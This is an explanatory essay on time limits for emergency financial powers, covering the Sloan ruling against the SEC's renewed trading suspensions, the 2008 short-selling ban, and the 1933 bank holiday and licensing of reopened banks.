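The SEC's best argument was that Congress knew about its renewals. In 1963 the agency described them to a House subcommittee, in one paragraph of a 30-page report. A Senate committee wrote that it "accepts this interpretation", and in 1964 Congress extended the suspension power to over-the-counter stocks. Rehnquist replied that a few isolated statements in thousands of pages did not show what Congress as a whole believed. He also cited a 1975 Senate report in which another committee told the SEC to use section 12(j) for long suspensions.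 This second answer is hard to reconcile with the first, since the 1975 report was also an isolated statement by a committee.

Pitt also argued that the 37 orders rested on three separate grounds: the manipulation, a change of management and a late annual report. But Sloan showed that the last two dated from March 1976, when the SEC had already issued 32 of the orders. The Court added that three grounds could justify at most three orders.

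Sloan also noticed that the SEC's list of orders left out one dated 25 December 1975. The justices asked Pitt whether the commissioners had all been in their offices on Christmas Day. He said that they would have voted a few days earlier, which is plausible, and they could still have reviewed the facts carefully before that vote. The SEC's public notices gave more reason to doubt that the commissioners had looked at the facts again. All but one repeated the same sentence about the public interest, so nobody outside the agency could tell whether they had.

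### A challenge that takes longer than the order

Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a case against an expired order is usually moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer change anything. A ten-day limit therefore protects the SEC as well as investors, because the suspension ends before any court can rule on it. Renewing the order does not help the challenger much, because each new order is formally separate.

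Sloan ran into this problem repeatedly. He challenged the first series, but trading had resumed before the appeals court heard his case. The second series was then under way, but in October 1975 the court decided that it knew too little about that series to rule on it. The SEC had offered him a hearing, but when he asked for it, the agency rejected his petition, partly because he had not sworn to its truth. In April 1976 it rejected a sworn petition as well. He returned to court on 23 April. Nine days later the SEC let the last order lapse, and it then argued that the case was moot. The appeals court ruled in his favour that November, and the Supreme Court did so in May 1978, two years after the suspension had ended.

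The Court could hear the case under an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The exception applies only if the action is too short for a court to review before it ends and the same person can reasonably be expected to suffer it again. Nobody disputed the first condition. On the second, the Court cited Canadian Javelin's record, which included two year-long series of suspensions within five years and reports in which staff called the company a "chronic violator". Sloan apparently still owned his 13 shares, and he also held other stocks that the SEC might suspend.

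Sloan thus got his ruling largely because the company he had invested in had a terrible reputation. A shareholder in Nano Magic would find the exception harder to use. He would have to show that another suspension was likely, or that the expired order was still hurting him. The loss of dealers' quotes might count as continuing harm, but the Court did not need to decide when such consequences keep a case from becoming moot, so it left the question open.

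A late ruling can also fail to remedy the suspension that led to it. The appeals court ordered the SEC to stop renewing suspensions, which helped future shareholders, but nobody compensated Canadian Javelin's shareholders for the 370 days of suspended trading.

### Brennan, Blackmun and the question of new facts

All nine justices agreed that the SEC had exceeded its power, but three did not sign Rehnquist's opinion. Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought the opinion concealed how "flagrantly abusive" the practice had been. He cited many suspensions that had lasted most of a year and one that had lasted 13 years, which would take about 475 ten-day orders.

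That longest suspension involved Continental Vending Machine, a bankrupt company. Pitt told the Court that officials handling the bankruptcy had asked the SEC to keep the stock suspended while they reorganised the business, and that the SEC would not do the same again. His explanation makes the case look less sinister, but it means the SEC used an emergency power for the convenience of a bankruptcy trustee. Rehnquist mentioned that the SEC had also used ten-day orders to keep a stock suspended while it decided whether to remove it from an exchange, a practice the legal scholar Louis Loss had criticised in 1961. In both cases the SEC reused an authority for another purpose, while in the Canadian Javelin orders it clearly extended one past its limit. The SEC did all this openly and told Congress about it, so a power can be abused without secrecy.

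Brennan's main concern was that the SEC did not give its reasons. Sloan had obtained some staff memoranda under the Freedom of Information Act, but the SEC had blacked out the recommendations. It had then required him to explain under oath why its undisclosed conclusions were wrong. Brennan called this "obscurantism run riot". He feared that the ruling would have no force unless the SEC published its reasons for each suspension, because nobody could tell whether a second order rested on new facts. The SEC has since improved a little. Its 2025 order against QMMM gave a reason, although in very general terms.

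Justice Harry Blackmun was less sure that the statute ruled out every renewal. He thought Congress had accepted restrained use of renewals in 1964. In a real emergency, he would have let the SEC issue a second order on the same facts if it could not warn the public of a suspected manipulation within ten days. He pointed out that section 12(j) does not help against wrongdoers outside the company, or during the weeks before a hearing. But he agreed that the SEC had gone much too far with Canadian Javelin by issuing 37 orders, all but the last without any finding of an emergency, and by giving shareholders no chance to dispute the facts for nearly the whole year.

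The ruling leaves open what the SEC may do when the facts are new. Rehnquist only assumed for the sake of argument that the SEC could issue another order after a second, unrelated fraud. The ruling also leaves unclear what counts as new. A footnote says that a change of management resulting from the original fraud does not count. But suppose the SEC suspends a stock on 1 June because anonymous posts claim that the company has invented a cancer drug, and on 10 June the same accounts claim that a hospital chain has placed a huge order. The second claim is a new falsehood, but it may be part of the same scheme.

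Sloan had argued for a simpler rule, that the SEC could never issue two suspension orders back to back, whatever it had discovered. He accepted that it could suspend a stock in January and again in March, even for the same reason. His rule would be easy to apply because it depends only on dates, but the SEC could evade it by leaving short gaps between its orders. Under the Court's rule a gap shouldn't help, because the limit applies to the circumstances and not to consecutive days. However, somebody has to judge whether the circumstances have changed. The SEC makes that judgement first, and a court may never check it because of the mootness problem.

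### What Congress wrote for whole markets

Rehnquist had told the SEC to ask Congress if it wanted longer suspensions. When Congress rewrote section 12(k) in 1990, it kept the ten-day limit for a single stock, now counted in business days, and did not provide for renewal. The New Republic links the Sloan ruling to a later 30-day cap on extended suspensions, but that cap applies only to emergency orders. The bar on successive orders for a single stock on the same facts still rests on the Court's interpretation.

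The SEC has also long had the power to close the whole market. Under the 1975 version of the statute, which Anderson quoted, it could suspend all trading for up to 90 days "with the approval of the President". The *Market Reform Act of 1990* replaced approval with the present condition, in section 12(k)(1)(B), that the President tell the SEC he does not disapprove. He can still veto a closure or end one that has begun, but he no longer has to endorse it. This may make it easier to get an answer from him in a fast-moving crisis, though the SEC still can't treat his silence as consent.

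The 90-day power seems never to have been used. It is a blunt tool, and the exchanges' circuit breaker already deals with sudden falls. The statute does not provide for a second 90 days. The reasoning in *Sloan* suggests that the SEC could not order another closure on the same facts, but no court has had to decide the question.

The 1990 Act also created the emergency order, in section 12(k)(2), which lets the SEC change market rules without the usual notice and public comment. The White House's *Statement by the President* (1990) gave the market breaks of 1987 and 1989 as reasons for the law. Congress defined an emergency as a major market disturbance, such as sudden and excessive swings in prices generally or a breakdown in the system for settling trades. It capped the orders at ten business days "including extensions", which ruled out the argument the SEC had made about Canadian Javelin.

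The SEC first used this power after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The markets were already closed, and the SEC used the power to relax rules for their reopening on 17 September rather than to stop trading. It let companies buy back their own shares without the normal limits on volume and timing, so that there would be more buyers, and let brokers ignore the days of closure when they calculated their capital. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Emergency Securities Response Act of 2001* (2001) describes these orders and how the SEC avoided the ten-day cap by using section 36 of the same statute, which gives it a general power, with no such time limit, to exempt people from the securities rules.

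The committee praised the SEC for this and insisted that it was lawful. It probably was, and an exemption harms fewer people than a prohibition does. But the episode shows that a cap on one power is of little use if an agency can get the same result through a related power with looser limits. The SEC could not have used section 36 to prolong a ban, because an exemption can't impose new rules.

Harvey Pitt, by then chairman of the SEC, asked Congress for more time. The committee proposed a first term of 30 business days, with extensions up to a total of 90 calendar days. But the law Congress eventually passed, as part of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, kept the first term at ten business days and let the SEC extend an order to a total of 30 calendar days.

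| Power | 1975 | 1990 | House bill of 2001 | Since 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one security | 10 days | 10 business days | No change | 10 business days |
| Suspend all trading | 90 days, if the President approves | 90 calendar days, if the President does not disapprove | No change | 90 calendar days, if the President does not disapprove |
| Emergency order | None | 10 business days, including extensions | 30 business days; 90 calendar days in all | 10 business days; 30 calendar days in all |

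The SEC can extend an emergency order beyond ten business days only if it finds that the emergency still exists and that the order is still necessary for one of the statute's purposes. The 2004 law also broadened those purposes and the definition of an emergency. A disturbance that prevents brokers or funds from operating, such as an attack on communications, can now qualify even if prices are stable.

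The extension clause gives the SEC part of the power it had claimed in 1978, since it can now continue an emergency measure on the same facts. Congress, however, specified what the agency must find and when it must stop. Because nobody outside the agency has to confirm the finding, the firm limit on an order is the thirtieth day, although the President can end the order sooner.

### The short-selling ban of September 2008

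The financial crisis of 2008 tested that limit. In July the SEC issued an emergency order restricting "naked" short selling (selling shares short without first borrowing them) in the stock of 19 financial companies. It took effect on 21 July, and the SEC extended it once, to 12 August.

The SEC went much further after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September. On 18 September it banned nearly all short selling in about 800 financial stocks, starting the next day. Dealers could still sell short as part of their ordinary business of quoting prices. The SEC soon allowed the exchanges to add companies, and the list grew to almost 1,000. It eventually included General Electric and General Motors, manufacturers with large interests in lending.

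The additions raise the question of favouritism, because many executives dislike short sellers and would welcome a ban on them. A company with a lending business did have some claim to protection from a banking panic. But the SEC had let exchanges choose which companies to add, and exchanges have a reason to please the companies they list, which pay them fees. This weakness in the ban's design does not prove that anyone abused it.

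When the first term ended on 2 October, after ten business days, the SEC extended the emergency order until three business days after the government's bank rescue plan became law, or 17 October at the latest. President George W. Bush signed the plan on 3 October, so the ban ended on the night of 8 October. It had lasted 14 trading days, or 20 calendar days, well inside the limit of 30. Tying the end to the rescue plan made sense because the ban was meant to hold off panic until Congress acted. The fixed date ensured that the ban would end even if the plan never passed.

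Ekkehart Boehmer, Charles Jones and Xiaoyan Zhang studied the ban's effects in *Shackling Short Sellers* (2013). They matched each banned stock with a similar one that traders could still sell short, and compared how the two changed. In large companies' stocks, short selling fell by about 77 percent. Trading in those stocks also became markedly worse, as the gap between buying and selling prices widened, each trade moved the price further, and prices swung more during the day. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang found little effect on the smaller half of the companies.

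The ban's effect on share prices is harder to establish. The stocks on the original list rose sharply when it began, but news of the bank rescue plan came out at the same time and would have raised them anyway. Boehmer and his co-authors therefore looked at companies that the exchanges added later, on days without such news. Those stocks did not rise comparably, which suggests that most of the original gain came from the rescue plan.

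In their comparison, the crisis itself could have made the banned stocks harder to trade, because nearly all of them were financial and most of the matched stocks were not. Alessandro Beber and Marco Pagano addressed this problem in *Short-Selling Bans Around the World* (2013) by using data from 30 countries. Some governments banned short selling in every stock, some only in financial stocks and some not at all, and the bans started and ended on different dates. If trading gets worse each time a ban starts, in different countries and months, the crisis alone is less likely to be the cause.

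Beber and Pagano found that the bans made stocks harder to trade and prices slower to reflect news, especially in falling markets. The bans did not hold prices up, except possibly for American financial stocks, where the rescue plan again makes the effect of the ban hard to isolate. Beber and Pagano saw the worst damage in small companies, while Boehmer and his co-authors saw it in large ones, perhaps because few people were shorting small American stocks to begin with. Regulators also tend to impose bans when markets are at their worst, which no comparison of dates can fully correct for. But both studies, using different methods, found that the bans made trading more expensive, and neither gives good evidence that the bans supported prices.

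The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, came to a similar view. At the end of 2008 he told Reuters that, knowing what it knew by then, the commission would probably not impose the ban again. The time limit had at least kept the mistake to three weeks.

The SEC introduced another emergency measure overnight in the same week, and its main requirement became permanent despite the 30-day limit on emergency orders. On 17 September 2008 the SEC ordered brokers whose customers sold shares short to deliver those shares by the normal settlement date, and restricted further short selling by brokers that failed to do so. The order had to end by 17 October. Before then the SEC adopted a temporary rule with much the same requirement, which took effect before the public had commented on it, and in July 2009 it made the rule permanent. This did not extend the order past the limit, because the SEC's power to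 make rules is separate and has its own procedure. The rule was also easier to justify than the ban, since it only required sellers to deliver what they had sold.

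## The bank holiday of March 1933 and how the banks were reopened

The national bank closure of March 1933 had no final deadline, unlike an SEC emergency order. After the first four days, each bank stayed shut until officials licensed it to reopen. By the end of the month, about 70 percent of the country's commercial banks had fully reopened and depositors were bringing their money back, though economists still disagree about why depositors returned.

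### Michigan closes its banks

State governors ordered the first closures. Nevada's banks closed in November 1932, but it was a small state. Michigan had nearly a million bank depositors, and the closure of its banks in February 1933 set off a national panic.

The trouble became acute at the Union Guardian Trust Company of Detroit, a bank with close ties to the carmaker Henry Ford. Depositors had been draining Detroit's banks since 1930. The trust company owed its depositors about $20.5 million, and it had already pledged much of what it owned to get a $15 million loan from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal agency that lent to banks. It needed another loan but had too little left to pledge. Under the rescue plan, Ford was therefore asked to subordinate his company's $7.5 million deposit, letting other creditors collect first.

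*Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (Awalt, 1969) describes what followed. Awalt was the acting Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised federally chartered banks, and he wrote his account 25 years later. On 13 February two of President Herbert Hoover's officials went to see Ford, who refused to help. Ford said that if the trust company did not open, he would withdraw $25 million the next morning from First National, another Detroit bank. (His grandson later disputed Awalt's figures for the Ford deposits.) Ford thought a crash had to come and might be a good thing, because everybody would have to get to work sooner. When he said the trust company was dead anyway, Commerce Secretary Roy Chapin warned him that its failure might spread.

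Awalt decided he could not let Detroit's two big national banks open the next day, because Ford would withdraw his money at the expense of the other depositors. At about one in the morning on 14 February, Governor William Comstock closed all of Michigan's banks for eight days. He later extended the closure until the national one began.

Awalt had at first opposed closing Michigan's banks because he was sure closures would spread to other states, and they did. Silber (2009) argues in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that Michigan's closure confirmed the public's fear that banks were unsafe, and so caused the panic it was supposed to prevent. Depositors in other states could now see that a governor might freeze their money overnight, so they had good reason to withdraw it first, much as traders may sell ahead of a trading halt.

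The governors of Ohio and Indiana publicly denied that they would close their banks. Maryland's governor said on 24 February that the recent withdrawals were unjustified, then announced that the state's banks would close the next day. By the evening of 4 March every state had some kind of restriction on banking. The Associated Press counted 28 states with closed banks, ten where some or most banks had closed, and eleven (including the District of Columbia) that limited withdrawals, often to 5 percent of a deposit. Indiana's governor still insisted that his state needed no bank holiday, although a new state law let its banks limit withdrawals to a tenth of 1 percent, or one dollar for a customer with $1,000.

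The Federal Reserve's weekly figures for currency in circulation, which Silber reproduces, show how much cash people took out and how quickly they returned it.

| Week ending (1933) | Currency in circulation | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | $5.47 billion | Michigan's banks still open |
| 15 February | $5.56 billion | Michigan closed the day before |
| 22 February | $5.70 billion | |
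| 1 March | $6.43 billion | Closures spreading between states |
| 8 March | $7.25 billion | Third day of the national closure |
| 15 March | $6.98 billion | Third day of reopening |
| 29 March | $6.07 billion | Most banks open |
| 5 July | $5.47 billion | |

### Gold, and two presidents who could not agree

Some depositors wanted gold instead of paper money. The government still exchanged dollars for gold at a fixed price, so anyone who expected a devaluation could profit by getting gold first. Wigmore (1987), in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?*, puts more weight on international causes like this than on Americans' fears about their own banks.

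The gold came from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which is made up of twelve regional Reserve Banks and a board in Washington. The law required the Reserve Banks to hold gold worth 40 percent of the notes they issued. On Friday 3 March the Reserve Bank of New York lost more than $200 million in gold and $150 million in currency, according to Awalt, and its gold ratio fell to 24 percent. It would soon have to borrow from the Reserve Bank of Chicago. Chicago's bankers expected this and ordered about $100 million of gold from their own Reserve Bank to keep it from going east. Each was protecting his own bank, as a depositor in a run protects his own savings, but together they made the shortage worse.

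A national closure would have stopped both drains, but Hoover would not order one alone. He had lost the election of November 1932, and Roosevelt would take office on 4 March. On the night of 2 March, Treasury Secretary Ogden Mills said Hoover would close the banks for three days if Roosevelt promised to call Congress into session to pass emergency laws. Hoover's attorney general had told him that the statute he would have to use, a wartime law of 1917, gave him very weak authority. Roosevelt thought Hoover had all the authority he needed and refused to commit to anything before becoming president.

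The two men did not speak directly that night. Mills, in Washington, telephoned Roosevelt's choice for Treasury Secretary, William Woodin, in New York. Woodin telephoned Roosevelt, who was also in Washington, and then called Mills back. At two in the morning Mills tried to reach Hoover and learned that he had gone to bed.

The deadlock continued the next night, so officials of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve tried to persuade individual governors to close their states' banks before Saturday morning. The governor of Illinois would not act before the governor of New York, who at first refused because nobody responsible in his state had asked him to. Governor Gifford Pinchot of Pennsylvania, who was staying in Washington, did not answer the telephone or the door until somebody sent a fire engine to the house. By morning New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and several other states had closed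 their banks, and none of the Reserve Banks opened.

Hoover's doubts about the law and his condition were both reasonable, since a closure without a plan for reopening had just failed in Michigan. But only Roosevelt could meet the condition, and he had no legal power yet and little wish to share the blame. So the emergency power went unused for two nights, even though officials in both administrations thought someone had to use it.

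### Four days, then no end date

Roosevelt issued *Proclamation 2039* (1933) at 1:00 a.m. on Monday 6 March. It suspended all banking transactions in the country through Thursday. Jabaily notes that the proclamation drew on drafts officials had written for Hoover. The stock exchanges also closed, although it did not mention them.

According to the magazine Financial History (2023), the Treasury's exceptions let customers get into their safe-deposit boxes, let savings banks pay out up to $10 for urgent personal needs, and let other banks do whatever business they considered essential to their communities. Shops gave credit and took cheques they could not yet cash, and some accepted streetcar tokens.

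The four-day limit put Roosevelt's advisers under pressure to find a way to reopen the banks. They managed it partly because much of the work had already been done. On 4 March Mills, by then out of office, dictated an outline of a plan and sent it to Woodin. Awalt already had a finished draft of a law for reorganising failed banks, written months earlier with a Federal Reserve lawyer. He also had a second draft that would let banks raise money by selling preferred stock (shares whose owners receive dividends before other shareholders). Both drafts became parts of the Emergency Banking Act, which Congress passed on Thursday 9 March, the day it assembled. Awalt was the only witness before the Senate's banking committee and recalled that the senators asked very few questions.

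The Act approved what the President had already done. On the same day, *Proclamation 2040* (1933) continued the closure until a further proclamation. This renewal had a stronger legal basis than the SEC's repeated orders against Canadian Javelin, because Congress had just voted for the policy. But it also removed the end date, so each bank now stayed shut unless an official acted to open it. Under the first proclamation, banks could have reopened on Friday 10 March unless somebody acted to keep them shut.

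Letting the closure lapse would have been dangerous because strong and weak banks would have reopened together on the Friday, while depositors were still anxious and knew no more about which banks were safe. The time limit had made officials produce a plan, but they needed more than four days to carry it out.

On Sunday evening, 12 March, Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio. He promised that the government would open only sound banks, and that money would be safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress. Banks began reopening the next morning.

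### How officials sorted the banks

On 4 March, Mills, Awalt and a few colleagues divided banks into three classes. Class A banks had enough cash and easily sold assets to pay every depositor at once. Class B banks would need help first, and Class C banks would have to reorganise or never reopen. Awalt guessed that about 2,200 of the 5,938 national banks were in Class A, but the true figure was about 2,600.

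Early on 8 March he telegraphed the twelve chief national bank examiners and asked each to classify the banks in his district by six that evening. A volunteer lawyer spent the night sticking coloured pins in a map to show where the sound banks were. The map, which Roosevelt thought was great, showed that the country would still be paralysed if only Class A banks opened.

The Act solved this by no longer requiring a bank to have the means to pay everybody immediately. Instead, a bank had to show that it was solvent, meaning that its assets were worth at least as much as its debts, and that it owned assets a Reserve Bank would lend against. Awalt told the senators that about 5,300 national banks could open with the new law, against 2,600 without it. No bank had become richer, but the change was defensible because a bank with good loans that it cannot sell quickly is the kind that fails needlessly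 in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

But solvency is much harder to judge than cash in hand, and the examiners had almost no time. They used the most recent of their regular twice-yearly examinations of national banks instead of carrying out new ones, according to *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023). Prices had fallen so far that a bank's loans and bonds were hard to value. Jesse Jones of the RFC later wrote that one man's guess was as good as another's.

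To reopen, a national bank needed recommendations from its district's chief examiner, an assistant in the Comptroller's office and Awalt, as well as approval from its regional Reserve Bank. The Treasury Secretary then issued the licence. He also licensed state-chartered banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System. State officials decided which of the other banks could reopen. Awalt and many of his colleagues thought this was a mistake, but federal officials knew too little about those banks to judge them in time.

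Licensed banks in the twelve Reserve Bank cities opened on Monday 13 March. Those in more than 250 other cities with a clearing house, where local banks settle payments with each other, opened on Tuesday. Those elsewhere could open from Wednesday. A bank's opening date therefore depended on its location as well as on officials' assessment of it.

Jaremski and colleagues tracked 16,790 commercial banks that were in business when the closure began. By the end of March, 11,793 had fully reopened, nearly 85 percent of them within the first week. Another 1,685 had reopened with restrictions, which only about half the states allowed. In Massachusetts, customers of such banks could at first withdraw only $10, for food, fuel or medicine. These limits usually did not apply to new deposits. In a broader count of the country's more than 18,000 banks, about 1,500 more received full licences by the end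 of June, and just under 4,000 either closed for good or needed substantial new capital before they could reopen.

### Emergency currency as a guarantee

The Act could protect a solvent bank from a run by letting it turn its loans into cash. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $1 million and holds $100,000 in cash and $900,000 in good loans to local businesses. If all its depositors try to withdraw at once, the cash soon runs out. Before the Act, the bank could borrow from its Reserve Bank only against certain kinds of short-term business debt, and the Reserve Bank needed gold behind the notes it issued. Title IV of the Act let Reserve Banks lend against a far wider range of assets and issue a new kind of note that needed no gold. The bank could then borrow against its loans and pay its depositors in the new notes, which people could use like any other money. Depositors who believed this had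 no reason to rush to withdraw, because the bank could pay them without selling its loans at a loss.

But the Act allowed the Reserve Banks to lend without requiring them to, and they might refuse assets that looked risky. They were cautious institutions, owned by their member commercial banks. Awalt and Woodin therefore insisted that a Reserve Bank approve each licence in its district. They reasoned that a Reserve Bank that had approved a bank would have to support it "one hundred per cent". Eugene Meyer, who headed the Federal Reserve Board, thought the Treasury should take responsibility. The Treasury won, but only after a bitter argument in which Meyer's staff brought in a stenographer to record what Woodin said, and Woodin eventually refused to attend further meetings.

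The Reserve Banks also wanted protection against losses. On 11 March Woodin telegraphed the Reserve Bank of New York a message from Roosevelt, who accepted that the Reserve Banks might lose money on these loans and promised to ask Congress to repay them. Silber found the telegram in the New York bank's archives. Congress had not authorized any repayment, and Roosevelt could not provide the money himself. The New York bank's directors were worried enough to resolve the next day that banks should reopen only with the directors' approval until the government legally accepted responsibility.

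No law guaranteed deposits in March 1933, and Roosevelt opposed deposit insurance. But the directors' minutes record that the Act made the Reserve Banks "in effect guarantors" of deposits in reopened banks. The New York Times reported on 13 March that bankers held nearly the same view. Silber suspects that Woodin, until recently one of those directors, may have let it reach the press, though he has no proof. Most Americans did not read the Times, but Raymond Moley, an adviser to Roosevelt, later explained that the plan was to win over business leaders and bankers first, and the general public through them.

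The banks ended up needing little of the new currency, because so few depositors wanted cash.

### What happened when the doors opened

In the four weeks to 8 March, currency in circulation had grown by $1.78 billion. By the end of the month, people had returned $1.18 billion of it, about two-thirds. Silber treats this as evidence that they trusted the reopened banks. The evidence is strong, since currency in circulation had barely moved in the same weeks of the previous three years. Some people may have returned money because they feared exposure. A Washington Post headline of 9 March announced that the government would identify hoarders of gold, and between 4 and 15 March people handed in $370 million in gold coin and gold certificates. But that fear doesn't explain why they also deposited ordinary banknotes.

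Share prices also rose. The New York Stock Exchange reopened on 15 March, and the Dow Jones index closed 15.34 percent above its level of 3 March. Silber checked whether this was unusual for so long a gap. That winter the Dow's daily movements had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 2.48 percent. Over the eight normal trading days between the two dates, the figure would be

2.48 × √8 ≈ 7.0 percent.

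The rise was about twice that (14.27 percent in the compounded form that Silber uses), so it was probably not just chance. It is less clear that the reopening of the banks caused all of it. The Chicago Tribune attributed some of the rise to Roosevelt's plans to cut federal spending by $500 million and to legalise beer.

Reopened banks behaved as though the danger had passed. According to Jaremski and colleagues, banks in the Federal Reserve System cut their borrowing from the Reserve Banks by $1 billion between 4 March and 5 April.

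### Why the holiday worked

Silber gives most of the credit to the guarantee. In his view, Roosevelt's speech would not have been enough without the Act, because financially literate people knew that officials could not have examined thousands of banks in a week.

Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021), in *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision*, credit bank supervisors with making Roosevelt's claim about the reopened banks believable. Earlier in the Depression, federal examiners had identified troubled banks but could not close them. During the holiday they could, and leaving thousands of banks shut showed depositors that the government would not declare every bank sound. Conti-Brown and Vanatta agree with Silber that the government stood behind the reopened banks, but they think he mostly ignores the role of supervision.

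However, officials sorted the banks only roughly. Wigmore complained that there were no standards for deciding which banks should reopen, and Jones admitted that a great many unsound ones did. The social historian Frederick Lewis Allen, writing in 1939, thought the panic might have returned if people had realised how impossible the task was. Depositors could see that some banks had stayed closed without knowing how carefully officials had chosen them. If the choices were often wrong, confidence in the reopened banks depended more on the guarantee.

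Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer tested what depositors learned from the reopening dates. Roosevelt had said on the radio that a bank opening later would be "in exactly the same status as the bank that opens tomorrow", but depositors didn't believe him. By July 1933, banks that had fully reopened in March had about 15 percent more assets than similar banks that reopened between April and July. Even the late banks with the most capital did worse at attracting deposits than the early banks with the least. Among national banks that survived the decade, the early reopeners were 6.6 percent larger than the late ones in 1932 and 39.6 percent larger in 1933, and a gap remained in 1940. In a revised summary, Jaremski and colleagues report that a delay of even a few days could put a bank at a disadvantage.

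They conclude that information about banks, rather than the promise of support, restored confidence. If a guarantee had made all reopened banks equally safe, they argue, the differences between banks that reopened early and late should have disappeared quickly. But those differences could have lasted even with a guarantee. A shopkeeper who needed to deposit his takings on 14 March had to choose a bank that was open, and once he had moved his account, a guarantee at his old bank gave him no reason to move it back. Some banks that reopened late may also have been weaker than their published accounts showed, since the study used accounts from June 1932 and examiners had seen later ones.

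The two explanations also account for different facts, since a guarantee can explain why people brought money back to banks at all, while the dates explain which banks received it. The holiday combined selection with support, so we cannot infer from its results how either would have worked alone. Michigan closed its banks with neither, and withdrawals grew across the country. The comparison is imperfect because Michigan was a single state surrounded by others whose banks were open, but it is strong evidence that closing banks was not enough on its own to stop withdrawals.

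In a 1990 article that Silber disputes, Temin and Wigmore give the holiday little credit for the recovery in share prices, which they attribute to Roosevelt's later commitment to inflation and a cheaper dollar. They describe the markets in his first month as quiet, but share prices jumped on 15 March. Their argument is stronger for the following months, when the dollar fell and shares kept rising. It does not explain why depositors were queuing to return cash on 13 March, before Roosevelt's commitment was clear.

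Banks that reopened late were at a disadvantage for years, but this did surprisingly little damage to their towns. In a county where the share of banks that reopened in March was 10 percentage points higher, deposits were about 6 percent higher that summer and still nearly 2 percent higher in 1941. But Jaremski and colleagues found no effect on how quickly retail sales, wholesale trade, manufacturing or the number of high earners recovered. They suggest this was because firms could borrow from the RFC and other federal lenders when their local bank was weak.

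### Whether the licences were fair

The best-documented dispute concerned the Bank of America in San Francisco, which owed depositors more than $600 million. An examination completed in July 1932 had warned that its existing management and the economy would put it in jeopardy. A newer report did not show it to be insolvent, and Awalt was determined to open it because he feared that its closure would bring down banks from Chicago westwards. Calkins, the governor of the San Francisco Reserve Bank, refused to recommend opening it. Woodin and Awalt telephoned him at about six in the evening, Washington time, and he agreed at about two in the morning.

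Awalt mentions no new facts from those eight hours. Calkins may have been too cautious, and the wider risk was a sensible reason to want the bank open. But that reason applied only to a very large bank. A small-town bank with loans of the same quality was unlikely to have the Treasury Secretary argue for it until the middle of the night.

California's two senators, William McAdoo and Hiram Johnson, sat outside Woodin's office for part of that evening. A history of the bank claimed that it would not have opened without help from the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst. Awalt thought this absolutely incorrect, and wrote that he knew of no bank that opened because of political pressure. He was defending his own decisions long afterward and could speak only for what he had seen. Still, he is a fairly candid witness. When Roosevelt read him a draft of the radio talk, which promised to open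 only sound banks, Awalt started to object that there might be some exceptions. Roosevelt snapped that sound banks were all they were going to open, and Awalt said no more.

The wider pattern of licences looks mostly, but not entirely, like an honest attempt to find strong banks. Jaremski and colleagues found that larger banks, and those with more cash and capital, were more likely to reopen in March. A statistical model that also used local conditions predicted the right outcome for 77 percent of banks, only a modest improvement on the 69 percent or so that would be right if one assumed every bank reopened. Officials sometimes had information that the models lacked. All the study's models predicted an early reopening for Harriman National Bank in New York, which looked large and liquid on paper, but officials kept it shut, and its president was convicted of bank fraud the next year.

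Fewer banks reopened in counties that had swung to Roosevelt in 1932, which hints at political influence. Jaremski and colleagues suggest that officials may have been trying to win future votes, but keeping a town's bank shut seems unlikely to achieve that. Hard-hit places may have had worse banks and been readier to vote against Hoover, although the result remained after the researchers accounted for the fall in local retail sales. It was no longer statistically significant when they compared banks only with others in the same state. The evidence is too weak to show that officials used the licences to favour anyone.

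The split between federal and state authorities probably caused more unequal treatment than politics did. By the end of March, 81 percent of banks in the Federal Reserve System had fully reopened, compared with 64 percent of the state banks outside it. Wisconsin, Vermont and Iowa had fully reopened fewer than 35 percent of their banks, while Rhode Island and Wyoming had reopened more than 95 percent. Some of this variation reflected differences in the banks' health, but two similar banks could also be treated differently because they were in different states.

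### Depositors whose banks stayed shut

When the first round of licensing ended on 12 April, 4,215 banks with nearly $4 billion in deposits had not reopened, according to Silber. Customers of these banks had been unable to use their deposits for more than five weeks, and many would wait much longer. National banks without a licence by 16 March went to conservators, officials who took charge of a bank's records and assets while the government decided what to do with it.

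Many of these depositors would not get all their money back. Mills had already warned in his outline of 4 March that reopening some banks might require "scaling down" deposits, or paying customers less than the bank owed them. Before the Act, a small minority of creditors could block such a settlement and keep a bank shut. The Act made reorganisation easier, so depositors could get part of their money sooner, but those who objected might have to accept the loss. In Detroit, officials created a new bank, which used RFC money to pay out a large percentage of the frozen deposits. Neither Silber nor Jaremski and colleagues give a national total for depositors' final losses. Federal deposit insurance began on 1 January 1934, covering up to $2,500 per account, but it was not retroactive.

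The holiday did not cause most of these losses. If a bank owed $1 million and its assets were worth only $700,000, someone was going to lose $300,000. Had the bank stayed open, the first customers in line would have withdrawn all their money and the last would have received nothing. Closing it made it possible to share the loss, and prevented a depositor as large and well informed as Ford from leaving it to everyone else. However, customers of a sound bank went without their money if officials in Washington or the state capital misjudged the bank, and the second proclamation gave no date by which they would get it back.

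## How the legal authority used in 1933 outlasted the holiday

Most banks reopened within a week of 13 March 1933, but presidents kept using the law behind the closure for more than 40 years. Congress had passed that law for the First World War. When it approved the bank holiday, it extended the law to any national emergency a president declared, and set no end date for the wider power. Presidents later used it to restrict gold, consumer credit, foreign investment and imports. In 1977 Congress confined the old law to wartime and wrote a narrower one for other emergencies, but many emergencies declared under the new law have lasted for years.

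### A wartime law in peacetime

The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 was one of 22 laws that gave President Woodrow Wilson control over private property during World War I, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a history written for Congress (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024). Section 5(b) of the Act let the President "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" foreign-exchange dealings, exports of gold and currency, and some transfers of credit. Congress ended many of the war powers in 1921 but kept this Act because the government still held a large amount of property seized from foreign owners. Section 5(b) was therefore still in force in 1933 for a reason unrelated to banks.

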